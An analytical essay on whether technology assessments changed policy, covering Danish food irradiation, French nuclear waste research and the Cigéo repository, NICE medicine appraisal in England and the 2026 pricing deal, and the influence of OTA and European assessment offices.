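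The British government was confident that food irradiation was safe, and told the House of Commons that there was no evidence of a toxic hazard up to an average dose of 10 kilograys (Hansard, 1989). A kilogray is 1,000 joules of radiation energy per kilogram of food. Denmark therefore had scientific advice available in favour of irradiation when it decided to restrict it.

The European Commission proposed a directive on irradiated food on 9 December 1988, according to an earlier answer in Hansard (1989), so Denmark soon needed a position on it. The Board's panel met from 22 to 24 May 1989. The research committee helped organise the conference, which gave the panel a closer link to politicians than a mailed report would have. The Folketing then decided against irradiation, except for dry spices.

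The irradiation case is stronger than the 1987 one on timing and access, but others soon reached almost the same position. On 11 October 1989 the European Parliament voted by 263 to 66, with 10 abstentions, to reject the Commission's proposal. It offered 36 amendments that would have allowed irradiation only for spices, condiments and dried aromatic plants, according to its *Foods and food ingredients treated with ionising radiation. Framework Directive* (1989). The Parliament's French summary, *Denrées et ingrédients alimentaires traités par ionisation. Directive-cadre* (1989), adds that the ban on other foods was to begin at the end of 1992.

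Undine-Uta Bloch von Blottnitz, a German Green, wrote the report behind the European Parliament's vote. In November the German parliament asked its government for a study of irradiation. Bundestag (1990), the resulting report, covers ways to detect irradiated food and other methods of removing germs from spices. Given the European Parliament's vote, the Danish panel probably did not invent the exception for spices. Opposition to irradiation was also strong well beyond Denmark, so the Folketing would probably have restricted it even without the panel.

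### The Danish rule and European law

In April 1990 Denmark's Socialist People's Party objected to a bill on European Community food rules because it could indirectly approve treatments that Denmark did not allow, such as irradiation. The Danish parliament, Folketinget, recorded the objection in its committee report on the bill.

Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states did not agree on a law on food irradiation until December 1998, ten years after the Commission's proposal. The directives of 1999 began with a common list of permitted foods that contained only dried herbs, spices and vegetable seasonings. For other foods, countries could keep their existing permissions and restrictions. The Danish policy has therefore lasted, and its exception for spices now matches a European rule.

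It is harder to tell whether the policy changed what food companies did. When the negotiators reached their agreement, only France, Belgium and the Netherlands irradiated food commercially, according to the European Parliament's *Foods and food ingredients treated with ionising radiation. Framework Directive* (1998). Danish firms were therefore like those in most other member states. Germany and Sweden had banned the method. Crediting the Danish panel with the absence of irradiated food in Danish shops would require evidence that companies had wanted to sell it and gave up because of the Folketing's decision.

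### Did politicians listen?

Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, studied the conferences' impact more broadly. He surveyed members of the Folketing by post, interviewed some of them in depth, and used a representative opinion poll to measure public awareness of the conferences. He concluded that citizen participation should support elected bodies' own assessment of technology rather than replace it, and thought it more likely to be effective where it was connected to a strong and articulate civil society.

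The 1987 case fits that second conclusion. NOAH's letter and the meetings Hilden described put pressure on politicians before the panel did, and a panel's doubts carry more weight when politicians keep hearing the same ones from voters. But a survey of politicians is limited evidence of influence, because they can honestly say that a conference was useful even if they would have voted the same way without it.

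In *Listened to, but not heard!*, Lassen (2018) examined the Danish parliament's 2002 and 2015 debates on genetically modified food, looking for three kinds of concern that were visible in public discussion at the time. The debates left out core concerns that raised fundamental questions about the technology, notably the feeling that such food was unnatural. Lassen warned that this omission could damage politicians' legitimacy and leave people disillusioned with parliament.

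The Board had held a conference on genetically modified food in 1999, according to a list kept by the Co-Intelligence Institute, an American group that promotes citizen deliberation. Despite this recent panel, and Denmark's reputation for holding them, members of parliament passed over a common objection in their debate. Lassen compared the debates with public concerns in general, so his study does not test the panels themselves. But it is evidence against the idea that the conferences had given those concerns a dependable route into parliament.

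The type of concern may explain the difference from 1987. Politicians could answer the fear of strange animals with a funding rule that was cheap and easy to explain. They had no similar answer for people who thought modified food was wrong because it was unnatural, since safety tests and risk limits do not address that objection.

Like the members of the TAMI project, Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at ease with radical knowledge*, think it is a mistake to judge such exercises only by their effect on policy. They connect the Danish search for consensus with Denmark's idea of itself as a nation, and argue that public deliberation also helps to build institutions and identities. They quote a British House of Lords committee, which wrote in 2000 that Danish bodies such as the Board "offer reassurance and, to some extent, involvement". In 1987 the majority needed such reassurance for frightened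 voters because it wanted biotechnology research.

The two famous cases also come from a much longer series. The Co-Intelligence Institute lists 22 conferences between 1987 and 2002, on subjects from fishing to electronic identity cards. With that many panels on disputed subjects, some political decisions would have matched a panel's advice by coincidence.

Both panels probably gave politicians more reasons to do what they were already willing to do, and there is little sign that either changed a majority's mind. The gene technology panel reaches outcome level 1 because it supplied an argument in the final debate, although the Folketing rejected the conclusion that Olesen drew from it. The animal restriction did change an official plan, but the dates and speeches do not support crediting the panel with it. The irradiation panel also reaches level 1. It has the stronger claim to level 2, because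 it met at the right time and a parliamentary committee helped organise it, but that level would require a speech or committee paper showing that members relied on the panel's statement when they chose the policy.

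## French research on nuclear waste, from 1990

The link between assessment and law is easier to trace in France than in Denmark, because the politician who led the French assessment also handled the bill that followed. In 1990 Christian Bataille, a Socialist member of the National Assembly, examined the plan to bury France's most dangerous nuclear waste. His recommendations went into a law of 30 December 1991, which postponed the decision on burial for up to fifteen years and ordered research on alternatives. Parliament still chose burial in 2006.

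Bataille did this work for OPECST, the French Parliament's technology assessment office. Nuclear power was one of the main reasons the office was created in 1983. Parotte (2019) explains in *OPECST et le nucléaire* that ministries had settled the nuclear programme among themselves in the 1970s, without giving Parliament a say.

In 1990 OPECST consisted of eight deputies and eight senators. For each study, one or two members act as rapporteurs, who hold the hearings, write the report and make recommendations. They can then defend those recommendations in committee, propose amendments and vote on them, which OTA's staff had to leave to members of Congress.

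### The dispute over test sites

Nuclear engineers had considered launching the waste into space, sinking it into the seabed or placing it where one oceanic plate slides under another. By the 1980s most specialists thought the only realistic solution was to bury it about 400 metres down in granite or clay. The rock would hold the waste in place after its containers had corroded, so later generations would not need to guard it. Burial was also cheaper than the more ambitious alternatives and did not interfere with France's plans for its reactors, according to Barthe (2002), in *Tornar discutível*.

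In 1987 the waste agency Andra, then a branch of France's Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), was surveying the rock at four sites for an underground laboratory that could lead to a permanent repository. Bataille later said in a 2013 interview in Andra's magazine *Cigéo* that the CEA had picked the sites on technical criteria alone, without considering what residents thought. Environmental groups and most local politicians objected to the secrecy and doubted that anyone could guarantee how the rock would behave over such a long time. The conflict lasted three years and often turned violent.

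On 9 February 1990 Prime Minister Michel Rocard stopped the work. His office wanted "a return to calm", according to its communiqué, reproduced on the government information site Vie publique. Barthe adds that the government feared the dispute would spread to the whole nuclear industry, whose reputation Chernobyl had badly damaged. Rocard then asked OPECST to look into the matter. Bataille remarked years later that the French executive must be desperate when it turns to the legislature to solve a problem.

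The halt therefore came before the assessment, and OPECST can claim no credit for it.

### Bataille's inquiry

Bataille was a former literature teacher who had entered Parliament in 1988 and knew little about nuclear power. Barthe suspects that Bataille was chosen mainly for this reason, since neither side could accuse him of having taken a position. Bataille's inquiry lasted seven months, according to EPTA's *Management of high activity nuclear wastes*, an entry in the project database of Europe's parliamentary assessment offices.

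About 40 people testified, including nuclear managers, scientists, local politicians and opponents of burial. They appeared one after another and did not debate face to face. Anyone with a question for another witness had to give it to Bataille in writing, and he decided whether to ask it. He pushed environmental groups, who wanted to reject burial on moral grounds, into discussing the safety of different kinds of storage. He also made the nuclear agencies explain why they had dropped other lines of research.

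The most important of these was separation and transmutation. Chemists separate the long-lived radioactive elements from the rest of the waste, and physicists then bombard them with neutrons to turn them into elements that decay sooner. Radioactivity falls to about a thousandth after ten half-lives, which takes 300 years for an element with a half-life of 30 years and 240,000 years for one with a half-life of 24,000. Transmutation would shorten the time for which geologists had to predict how the rock around the buried waste would behave, though it might not make burial unnecessary.

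A commission under Raimond Castaing had recommended this research in the early 1980s, with little result. In 1990 the CEA had only 20 researchers on it and had spent just 50 million francs since 1983. Andra had 80 people working on deep burial and was spending more than 200 million francs on it that year alone. Castaing and other former members of his commission used Bataille's hearings to repeat their advice.

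### From the report to the law

Bataille submitted his report on 14 December 1990. According to EPTA's entry, his proposals were "practically all embodied" in the law, but the entry reads like OPECST's own account. Parotte, who studied 27 years of OPECST's work on nuclear waste, finds that Parliament adopted every recommendation. The table compares her summary of the report with the text of the law in Journal officiel's *Loi no 91-1381 du 30 décembre 1991 relative aux recherches* (1992).

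| Recommendation in 1990 | Law of 30 December 1991 |
|---|---|
| Study other options besides deep burial | Article 4: research on separation and transmutation, on reversible or irreversible storage deep underground, and on packaging and long-term storage at the surface |
| Build several underground laboratories before choosing a solution | Article 4 mentions laboratories in the plural; Article 11 bans storing waste in them |
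| Have independent experts review the research | Article 4: a national evaluation commission with twelve members |
| Make Andra independent | Article 13: Andra becomes a separate public body under three ministries |
| Involve local politicians and residents | Article 6: consultation before any preliminary work; Article 14: a committee at each laboratory, at least half of it local politicians |
| Give Parliament a larger role | Article 4: yearly reports, then an overall evaluation and a bill within fifteen years |

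The match is close, though some of the new bodies were less independent than they sound. Parliament's two chambers chose half of the evaluation commission's members from OPECST's nominees, and the government appointed the other half. The local prefect, who represents the government, chaired the committee at each laboratory.

The deadline clause also favoured deep burial over the other two lines of research, because a repository was the only facility Parliament planned to vote on. Within fifteen years, the government had to send Parliament a bill authorising, if appropriate, a *centre de stockage*. The same article uses *stockage* for deep burial and a different word, *entreposage*, for keeping waste at the surface.

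The law started as a government bill, which the industry minister, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, presented to the Assembly in June 1991. Bataille was the Assembly's rapporteur, and Henri Revol, another OPECST member and a former CEA engineer, was the Senate's. Among other changes, Parliament added a new opening article on the principles of waste management, which appears in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif aux recherches sur la gestion des déchets radioactifs* (1991).

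Without OPECST's assessment, the law very probably would not have ordered research on transmutation. The idea came from Castaing's commission, but the nuclear agencies had largely ignored it for years, and it became law only after OPECST took it up. The protests explain why France needed a new policy by 1991, and Rocard had already said he wanted a more open process, but neither explains the research on transmutation.

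### What became of the three lines

In 1992 the government appointed Bataille as mediator to find a place that would accept a laboratory. In 1998 it chose Bure, on the border between the Meuse and Haute-Marne departments in eastern France, and Andra began building there in 2000. Bure was not one of the four sites from 1987. By 2000 the government also had a list of fifteen candidates for a second site, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Question orale n° 1094*. But it never built a second laboratory, so French researchers could not study another rock in the same way to compare it with the clay at Bure.

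The other two lines got more attention than before. According to Contrepoints (2015), in June 1992 the government made the restart of Superphénix, an experimental fast reactor, depend partly on a report about its value for transmutation research under the new law. In 1996 Bataille reported that transmutation research was in difficulty, partly because of the industry's economic choices. He asked for more work on long-term surface storage, as a real alternative to burial, and on ways to make burial reversible. Both topics were added to the research programmes, and in 1999 the CEA hired 60 people to study surface storage.

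That is good evidence that the law and OPECST's follow-up changed what scientists worked on. It is weaker evidence about the balance between the lines of research, because judging that would require yearly spending on each line to compare with the 1990 figures. The law also had the side effect of concentrating official attention and research money on the most dangerous waste, and in 2000 OPECST called for a plan covering all radioactive waste, according to a later report on the Sénat website.

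OPECST then began to narrow the options it had opened. In 2001 Bataille concluded that surface storage could never be a permanent solution. In 2005 he and Claude Birraux, a conservative deputy, said all three methods were valid but gave each a different role, according to the summary of their report. Surface storage would hold waste temporarily, transmutation might treat waste from future reactors, and deep burial was the only long-term solution that France could carry out. They also proposed putting the repository near the Bure laboratory, although OPECST had said in the 1990s that hosting a laboratory did not mean hosting a repository.

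The law of 28 June 2006 followed this advice. Parliament made deep burial the reference solution, required it to remain reversible for 100 years and continued research on the alternatives. Birraux and Revol proposed 109 amendments, and by OPECST's count Parliament adopted all of them. Parliament rejected one important recommendation, to put the money for the project under independent public control, and left that responsibility with the companies that produced the waste.

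OPECST was not alone in recommending burial. The nuclear safety authority also concluded in 2006 that it seemed unavoidable.

The 2006 law also required a national plan for all radioactive waste, five years before a European directive made such plans compulsory. Michèle Rivasi, a Green deputy, had proposed one in OPECST's 2000 report. According to Parotte, OPECST never asked Rivasi to report on the subject again, while Bataille was its rapporteur on nuclear waste ten times.

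### Reversibility and the state of Cigéo

Reversibility means that later generations can take the waste out or change the plan. Supporters of the 1980s burial scheme wanted the opposite, a repository that nobody would ever have to think about. Under the 1991 law, any permit for deep storage had to be temporary unless Parliament later allowed exceptions, and the operator had to remove the waste when the permit ran out.

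Another law, in July 2016, defined reversibility for Cigéo, the planned repository. OPECST members had tried several times to slip a definition into more general bills, and Parotte criticises them for not holding their usual hearings first. Two of the law's sponsors were senators from the Meuse, where Andra wants to build.

Andra applied for permission to create Cigéo in January 2023. The safety authority adopted its opinion on 25 November 2025 and explained it nine days later at a hearing recorded in OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 217* (2025). The authority considered Andra's safety case good enough for a public inquiry, but wanted more evidence at later stages. Its president had recused himself because he used to run Andra, and he did not attend the hearing.

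Maxime Laisney, a deputy on OPECST, asked how the authority could approve the file while requesting so much more information about fire, the sealing of the tunnels and other basic matters. He counted sixteen new requests on reversibility alone. He also regretted that France had abandoned the other options so quickly, and cited the former head of a working group on alternatives, who thought only storage just below the surface would convince the public that the waste could be retrieved.

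The public inquiry ran from May to 16 July 2026 and drew 3,166 contributions, according to nuclear-news' *Cigéo Nuclear Waste Project Receives Favorable Opinion With Two Reservations* (2026). In August the inquiry commission gave a favourable opinion. It wanted Parliament to have more control over the pilot phase and the scheduled reviews of reversibility, according to Yaktu's *Cigéo reçoit un avis favorable, mais pas encore l’autorisation de création* (2026). The government has not yet authorised the project, which officially costs €33.36 billion, but could do so by decree in 2028.

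Cigéo would hold about 83,000 cubic metres of waste some 500 metres underground. Reflets de la physique (2018) gave an opening date of around 2035, but the target for a partial opening is now 2050. After the pilot phase, Parliament has to pass another law on reversibility before the site can operate fully, and only a law can close it for good. Andra is building a trial storage cell in the Bure laboratory, according to its web page *Cigéo* (November 2026).

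### Did the process buy acceptance?

Critics of such consultations say that governments use them to make a finished decision look democratic. Barthe describes how people made this criticism of the 1991 law, which they saw as a way of reaching the original goal in small steps. Bataille's conduct gave their view some support. During the hearings he said that reviving transmutation research would help "create a climate" in which people saw scientists doing everything possible to find the best solutions for the burial programme. He also took up more suggestions from local politicians, who were readier to compromise, than from the associations. One of the politicians' suggestions was economic support for the areas involved, and the law allowed for a publicly funded body to provide it.

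Barthe rejected the critics' view as too simple. In his account, the hearings turned burial from a settled industrial project into one research option among several. They also brought in members of Parliament and scientists who previously had no part in the decision. But he was writing in 2002, before Parliament chose burial in the 2006 law. That choice weakened his case, although it does not prove that the fifteen years of research before it were a sham.

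The competition was probably never equal, because burial started with far more money and staff. OPECST complained in 1996 and 2011 that the industry was neglecting transmutation, and by 2011 it was also accusing Andra and the waste producers of negotiating costs behind closed doors. Most specialists had favoured burial before Bataille began, and other countries chose it without him, including Finland, which has already built its repository. France would therefore very likely have chosen deep burial even without the 1990 report.

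OPECST's success made it less neutral. Bataille had been useful in 1990 because he had no history with the subject, but he went on to evaluate a programme he had helped design. By 1998 he was dismissing a quick exit from nuclear power as wishful thinking. In 2017 OPECST called Cigéo the only option for long-term safety without human supervision. Parotte thinks OPECST had come to support the project it was supposed to assess.

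Much of the 1990 report's effect was on procedure, such as the evaluation commission, the local committees and the repeated votes in Parliament. Its effect on the repository itself is less certain. Reversibility affects the design, but Andra has not built the repository, and the waste is still meant to stay there. The effect on research is clearer, because scientists worked on surface storage and transmutation under a law that closely followed an assessment. The case reaches outcome level 3 for what France researched and level 2 for how it plans to dispose of the waste.

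## Medicines in the English health service

Bataille's proposals needed a vote in Parliament before they bound anyone, and OTA listed options for Congress. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), a public body founded in 1999, can commit the National Health Service (NHS) to paying for a medicine without a parliamentary vote. NICE evaluates the benefits and costs of medicines and devices, often to decide whether the NHS should pay for them, which is called health technology assessment.

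*The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Constitution and Functions)* (2013), a set of government regulations, requires health bodies such as NHS England to fund treatments that NICE recommends in a technology appraisal. They must do so from their existing budgets, normally within three months. NICE can give them longer if hospitals first need staff, training or equipment, or if the medicine is not yet available in England. NICE's *Implementing technology appraisal guidance in the NHS* (2018) gives a limit of 30 days for cancer medicines. Ministers can choose which treatments NICE appraises, but the regulations forbid them to dictate the result.

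### From a medicine to a verdict

NICE first decides which patients might take the medicine and which existing treatment to compare it with, often before the medicine has a licence. The company then submits its evidence, outside experts review it, and an independent committee discusses it at one or more meetings. NICE also has to consult people with an interest in the result. It then issues final draft guidance, which people can appeal on certain grounds.

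Much of the committee's discussion is about the cost of a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health or its equivalent. To measure quality of life, researchers usually give patients a short questionnaire on mobility, self-care, everyday activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. As NICE explains, a formula based on the public's views of different health states converts the answers into a single score, where 1 is full health and 0 is a state as bad as being dead. Multiplying the score by the number of years gives the number of QALYs, so four years at 0.5 count as two QALYs.

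In an invented example, patients on the current treatment for a cancer live for two years at a quality of 0.6, which makes 1.2 QALYs. A new drug gives them three years at 0.7, or 2.1 QALYs, a gain of 0.9. A course of the drug costs £48,000 and the current treatment costs £3,000. Dividing the extra £45,000 by 0.9 gives £50,000 per QALY, which economists call the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio. The calculation leaves out refinements such as counting later years for less.

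NICE's standard range is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, so the committee would probably refuse the drug at that price. But the company can offer the NHS a confidential discount. The table gives the highest price at which the drug would meet each limit, including the two that applied until April 2026.

| Limit per QALY | Highest price for a course | Discount needed |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 (old lower limit) | £21,000 | 56% |
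| £25,000 (new lower limit) | £25,500 | 47% |
| £30,000 (old upper limit) | £30,000 | 38% |
| £35,000 (new upper limit) | £34,500 | 28% |

At £25,500 the drug would very likely pass. Between £25,500 and £34,500 the committee would also consider factors such as how uncertain the evidence is and whether the drug is innovative. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) describes the same approach for the old range. In this example, the higher limit also lets the company charge up to £4,500 more for a drug that works no better than before.

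Committees have been more flexible than the range suggests. *Estimating the shares of the value of branded pharmaceuticals* cites an estimate that they were more likely to accept a medicine than refuse it until its cost passed about £40,000 per QALY. *Normative grounds for NICE decision-making*, a review of 29 studies, found that cost-effectiveness was central but that ten other factors mattered, including rarity, clinical need and pressure from interested parties. NICE has a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000 for treatments of very rare diseases.

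### What the NHS uses and pays

NICE recommends 91 percent of the treatments it evaluates, or about 70 a year, which implies that it rejects about seven. It expects the higher range to add three to five medicines or new uses a year, which is a rough guide to how often the cost limit determines whether a medicine is recommended. NICE would have recommended most medicines under either range, and the limit mainly affects their price.

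Other measures of NICE's effect on use are less direct. The funding duty ensures that a patient can get a recommended medicine but does not oblige doctors to prescribe it. A study in the Lancet estimated that medicines recommended by NICE produced 3.75 million healthy life years between 2000 and 2020. It also modelled a net loss of health over the same period, because the NHS could have spent the money on other care. Neither estimate measures NICE's own effect, since the NHS would have bought some of these medicines anyway.

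Comparisons of access between countries give mixed results. NICE cites a 2024 report by the European industry federation that ranked England sixth among 36 European countries for the availability of medicines. But of the medicines launched worldwide between 2012 and 2021, 59 percent were available in the United Kingdom, against 61 percent in Germany and 85 percent in the United States. These industry figures appear in *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, an article generally favourable to higher drug prices. It also notes that NICE's approval rate leaves out medicines that companies never submit.

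The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Is the government's pricing dispute with industry affecting medicines access for patients?* credits NICE with keeping the cost of new medicines low. That is plausible, because a company that refuses to lower its price risks losing the whole English health service as a customer. But a separate agreement also keeps prices low by making companies pay back part of their income from branded medicines, at a rate of 23 percent in 2025. *A year of uncertainty* (2026), a survey by the ABPI, the British drug industry's trade association, found that 55 percent of companies considered that agreement the most important thing to reform, against 38 percent for NICE's limits.

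### A trade deal changes the limit

NICE began in 1999 without an explicit limit. In 2004 it adopted the range of £20,000 to £30,000, which reflected its committees' past decisions, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025). The range then stayed the same for over twenty years, so inflation made it steadily stricter.

It changed because of American tariffs. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Inside the £64bn pharma deal that could cost more lives than Covid* (2026) traces the change to a text message from early 2025 about "a big problem coming down track re pharma tariffs". On 1 December that year, the British and American governments announced a deal. The United Kingdom would pay 25 percent more for new medicines and cut the industry's repayment rate to 15 percent or less, according to the US Department of Commerce's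 *U.S. Government Announces Agreement in Principle with the United Kingdom* (2025). In return, the United States exempted British medicines and medical technology from some tariffs.

Only NICE's board could then change the range, and only for reasons connected with health and social care. Eight days after the deal, the government proposed giving the health secretary the power to set it. Ministers argued that elected politicians should decide how much public money goes to medicines and that they, unlike NICE, could take the economy into account. Of the 203 people and organisations that responded to the consultation, 76 percent opposed a related plan to let NICE make the resulting changes without consultation. Many also feared political interference. The government went ahead with both proposals in March 2026 (Department of Health and Social Care, *Changes to NICE regulations*, 2026), and the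 new range took effect in April.

The ministers' argument has some merit, since the science of a drug cannot determine how much a country should spend on it. NICE's committees still decide on each medicine. But the limit strongly affects those decisions, and a government can now raise it to settle a trade dispute.

Ministers had worked around NICE before, by setting up the Cancer Drugs Fund in 2011 to pay for cancer medicines that NICE had rejected or not yet appraised. The fund later became part of NICE's process and can now pay for a medicine when the evidence is too weak for a normal recommendation. The 2026 change goes further because it applies to every standard appraisal.

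Health economists disagree about the cost of the deal. An analysis in the BMJ, summarised by BMJ Group (2026), put the extra cost to the English NHS at £44.7 billion by the end of 2036. It estimated that if the government provided no new money, the loss of other care would cause 229,000 additional deaths. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* objects that the BMJ analysis counted neither the health gained from the new medicines nor the fall in their prices once patents expire. As a reason to distrust the method, it adds that the same calculation attributes over 100,000 deaths to a recent pay rise for hospital doctors. In September 2026 the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, to examine the deal's value for money (Bone, 2026).

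The objection about missing benefits is sound, though the benefits may be small. NICE expects only a few more approvals a year, so much of the money will probably go on higher prices for medicines it would have recommended anyway. The industry's trade association is more hopeful, and estimated in November 2026 that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the higher range (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*).

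### Do companies develop different medicines?

NICE has power over English health budgets, but this does not automatically give it influence over how companies develop medicines. By the time it appraises a medicine, the company has usually finished the main trials. To affect development, NICE has to influence what companies do years earlier, when they expect that they will eventually need its approval.

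*Companies' Health Technology Assessment Strategies and Practices* (Wang, McAuslane and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed figures. It uses data from nine international companies on 169 medicines between 2014 and 2018. For 65 of the 104 licensed products, or 63 percent, the companies had built the requirements of assessment bodies into their plans for gathering evidence. The share ranged from 37 to 100 percent across companies. Of those 65 products, 86 percent had a main outcome measure that assessment bodies would accept, 85 percent had a trial length chosen with those bodies in mind, and 65 percent had an evaluation of cost-effectiveness.

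These numbers probably overstate the influence. The companies reported on themselves, and nobody could check what their trials would have looked like otherwise. The most common requirement, at 92 percent, was safety measures, which licensing regulators demand anyway. The study also covered assessment bodies in seven countries, so it does not show how much of the influence was NICE's.

The same study's results for England are less favourable to NICE. Companies added information about local patients and treatments to 90 percent of their English submissions, yet NICE still asked for further evidence more often than any other country's agency. In 63 percent of those cases, it asked for a comparison with a treatment in local use. Companies had evidently adapted their submissions for England, but many had not designed their worldwide trials around English practice.

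Companies can also ask assessment bodies for advice before a trial starts, sometimes at a joint meeting with the regulator. Tafuri, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of parallel regulatory–health technology assessment scientific advice on clinical development*, examined what companies did after such meetings and found that they tended to change both the main outcome measure and the comparison treatment in response to the advice. On the comparison treatment, however, companies were more inclined to follow the regulator than the assessment bodies. This makes commercial sense, because a company can't sell a medicine in a market without a licence, while a refusal from one assessment body affects only part of its sales.

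The advice is confidential, which makes its effects hard to study. *Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Evidence Production for Health Technology Assessment* includes one participant's account of joint meetings about five products. According to the participant, the meetings led to changes in the design of phase III programmes, the large final trials before licensing, and gave staff concerned with payment more say in development decisions. The account is useful because it describes specific changes, but five products chosen by one person are weak evidence of how common such changes are.

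All this evidence concerns how companies test medicines. Better comparisons and outcomes that matter to patients are worthwhile, but they don't change the medicine being tested. To show that NICE also influences which medicines companies develop, researchers would need to find companies that dropped a compound, or moved money to another disease, because they expected NICE to refuse or underpay. Most available reports of companies pulling back concern delayed or cancelled launches in Britain, which affect British patients but not what the companies develop.

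The investment evidence has the same weakness. In September 2025 AstraZeneca paused a £200 million expansion of its Cambridge research site and complained about British medicine prices. In April 2026, after the deal, it announced £300 million of investment in Cambridge and Macclesfield, and its chief executive credited the new pricing arrangement. He had an interest in rewarding a government that had just raised prices. Even if he was right, the episode suggests only that prices affect where a company does its research, and gives no evidence about whether they affect which diseases it studies.

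### A small market and strict limits

Britain buys only a small share of the world's medicines, so the BMJ analysis concluded that higher British prices would do little for innovation. The reply called this a fallacy, because every country could make the same argument and together they would then pay too little for research. It cited economic studies that found that expected revenue drives drug development. Both points can be true, because NICE alone probably has little effect on a company's choice of research, but similar bodies in many countries could have a large effect. The companies in Wang's study were planning for several such bodies at once.

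Critics of strict limits also argue that low prices discourage useful research. Companies will develop fewer medicines if they expect to earn less, but the important question is whether the lost medicines would have been worth their price. *Estimating the shares of the value of branded pharmaceuticals* examines this with a numerical example that includes the years of lower prices after a patent expires. In that example, if the NHS pays more than £50,000 per QALY, the company collects more than the medicine's entire value, and patients as a group end up worse off because the money would have bought more health elsewhere.

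That result depends on a disputed estimate that the NHS can produce a QALY for about £15,000 by spending on other care. If the true figure is higher, a stricter limit does more harm to research for less benefit to patients. But the estimate would have to be badly wrong to justify having no limit. A limit also gives companies a reason to prefer medicines with large benefits over expensive ones with small benefits, though nobody has shown how often they act on it.

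NICE may also have more influence than the size of its market suggests. The American government now wants American drug prices to reflect those abroad, so a discount in England could cost a company money in the United States. Companies may respond by launching later in Britain or not at all. NICE's price limits would then affect foreign sales, but not in a way that an assessment body would want.

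NICE reaches outcome level 3 for the use of medicines in England. The causal link is stronger than in any of the earlier cases, because a recommendation creates a legal duty to pay and a refusal can force a company to cut its price, though the repayment scheme also holds down NHS spending. The evidence supports a more modest level 3 for changes in how companies test their medicines, an influence NICE shares with assessment bodies in other countries. It does not establish that NICE has changed which medicines companies develop.

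## Assessments that changed little

The cases so far are a biased sample, because people remember the assessments that seemed to matter. The four American disputes involved about a dozen of OTA's roughly 750 publications, or less than 2 percent. Three of that dozen, on missile defence, changed only the debate.

That percentage does not measure how often OTA influenced decisions, because the Congressional Research Service's total includes publications that OTA did not write to change a decision. OTA may also have had successes outside the dozen. Washington Monthly, a magazine sympathetic to OTA, credits it with Medicare's coverage of mammograms. It also says that Congress withdrew almost three quarters of the money for President Jimmy Carter's $86 billion synthetic fuel project after OTA doubted the project's value. These claims would have to pass the same tests as the others, and the fall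 in oil prices during the 1980s is an obvious alternative explanation for the synthetic fuel cut.

*Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, in the Office of Technology Assessment's archive, says the office influenced "many items of legislation" but gives no number.

### How Congress used the reports

The nearest thing to a count is a University of Pittsburgh thesis, *Use of energy policy research and/or analysis in congressional decision making*. It examines how Congress used energy studies from OTA, the General Accounting Office and the Congressional Budget Office in its decisions between 1979 and 1982. Congress used all of the studies in the minimal sense of admitting them into its deliberations, but members considered or adapted the contents of only some. Even then, they were most likely to use them for general enlightenment, support for a position or symbolic display.

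The same studies can look like a complete or partial success, depending on the definition. Most figures that assessment offices publish about themselves use something close to the looser definition.

*Policy analysis at OTA* (1993) reviews the Office of Technology Assessment's own work. Five OTA staff members reviewed 18 full reports, two from each of the office's nine programmes, and asked current and former congressional staff for their opinions. The programme managers chose the reports, so the sample may be biased in OTA's favour.

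Congressional staff thought very highly of OTA and praised its objectivity, but they were less happy with its timing and readability. Most of those still working in Congress said they usually had time to read only a report's summary. Four former staff members evaluated 12 reports and found a third so badly organised that they were extremely difficult to use. The reviewers themselves noted that eight of their 18 reports had no index.

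Reports also took a long time. *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (Graves, 2018) gives an average of 18 months and a cost of about $500,000 per study in 1994 prices. Some congressional staff complained about the wait when they were under pressure to legislate.

A report with few readers can still have an effect, because committee staff drafting a bill did look up the chapters they needed. But the reviewers judged the quality of the reports and did not trace what happened to any law or programme afterwards. OTA's excellent reputation is therefore weak evidence of its influence.

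### What European offices count

EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, in a version from January 2017, contains the offices' own descriptions of their impact.

| Office | Main evidence it gives |
|---|---|
| Germany (TAB) | Praise from members, reports on committee agendas, media coverage, and close to 70 requests in one round for 12 places |
| Netherlands (Rathenau Institute) | Quotations in parliamentary papers and the media, 10,000 website visitors a month, and two projects with "obvious" impact |
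| United Kingdom (POST) | Over 80 percent of 50 parliamentarians surveyed in 2009 had used its briefings more than once in a year |
| Norway (Board of Technology) | A front-page newspaper story on digital health care, and teaching material on privacy for almost a million pupils |
| European Parliament (STOA) | Growth of its governing panel from 15 to 24 members, and a survey of that panel and of parliamentary staff |

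The German, British and European Parliament offices admit that their impact is hard to assess, partly because bills seldom cite the studies behind them. The Austrian institute, part of an academy of sciences, says it is usually impossible to connect a project directly to a political decision.

The Dutch and Norwegian offices are more confident. The Rathenau Institute's best example is a project on the trade in body materials. By its account, a related documentary, *Baby for Sale*, led the cabinet to adopt an official position, and the government then started work on the legal problems the study had identified. That claim is specific enough to check against cabinet papers. The Norwegian teaching material did reach classrooms, but the Board produced it directly, so it is not an example of an assessment changing someone else's decision.

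The other evidence mostly measures popularity. Members of the Bundestag do not pay for the studies they request, so a long queue of requests shows only that they want studies that are free to them. Asking STOA's own panel whether it needs scientific advice is an even weaker test.

Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez (2003), in *Shaping the impact*, asked the directors of European offices about their work, using the three kinds of impact from the TAMI project. The offices had the most effect on knowledge and the least on action, and strong political effects were "few and far between". One example was a Danish report on food and genes, which started a political debate that ended in legislation, though the Danish interviewees said it was very difficult to attribute the law to the report. The small number of examples is significant because directors have good reason to mention their successes.

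More recent evidence from Germany is similar. Armin Grunwald, who heads TAB, writes that it has produced more than 200 reports and that the Bundestag "occasionally" uses the results directly for a decision. Grunwald (2026) gives three examples in *Science Advice to Parliaments*.

- After a study of nanotechnology, the Bundestag in 2003 called on the government to support research into the health risks of nanomaterials.
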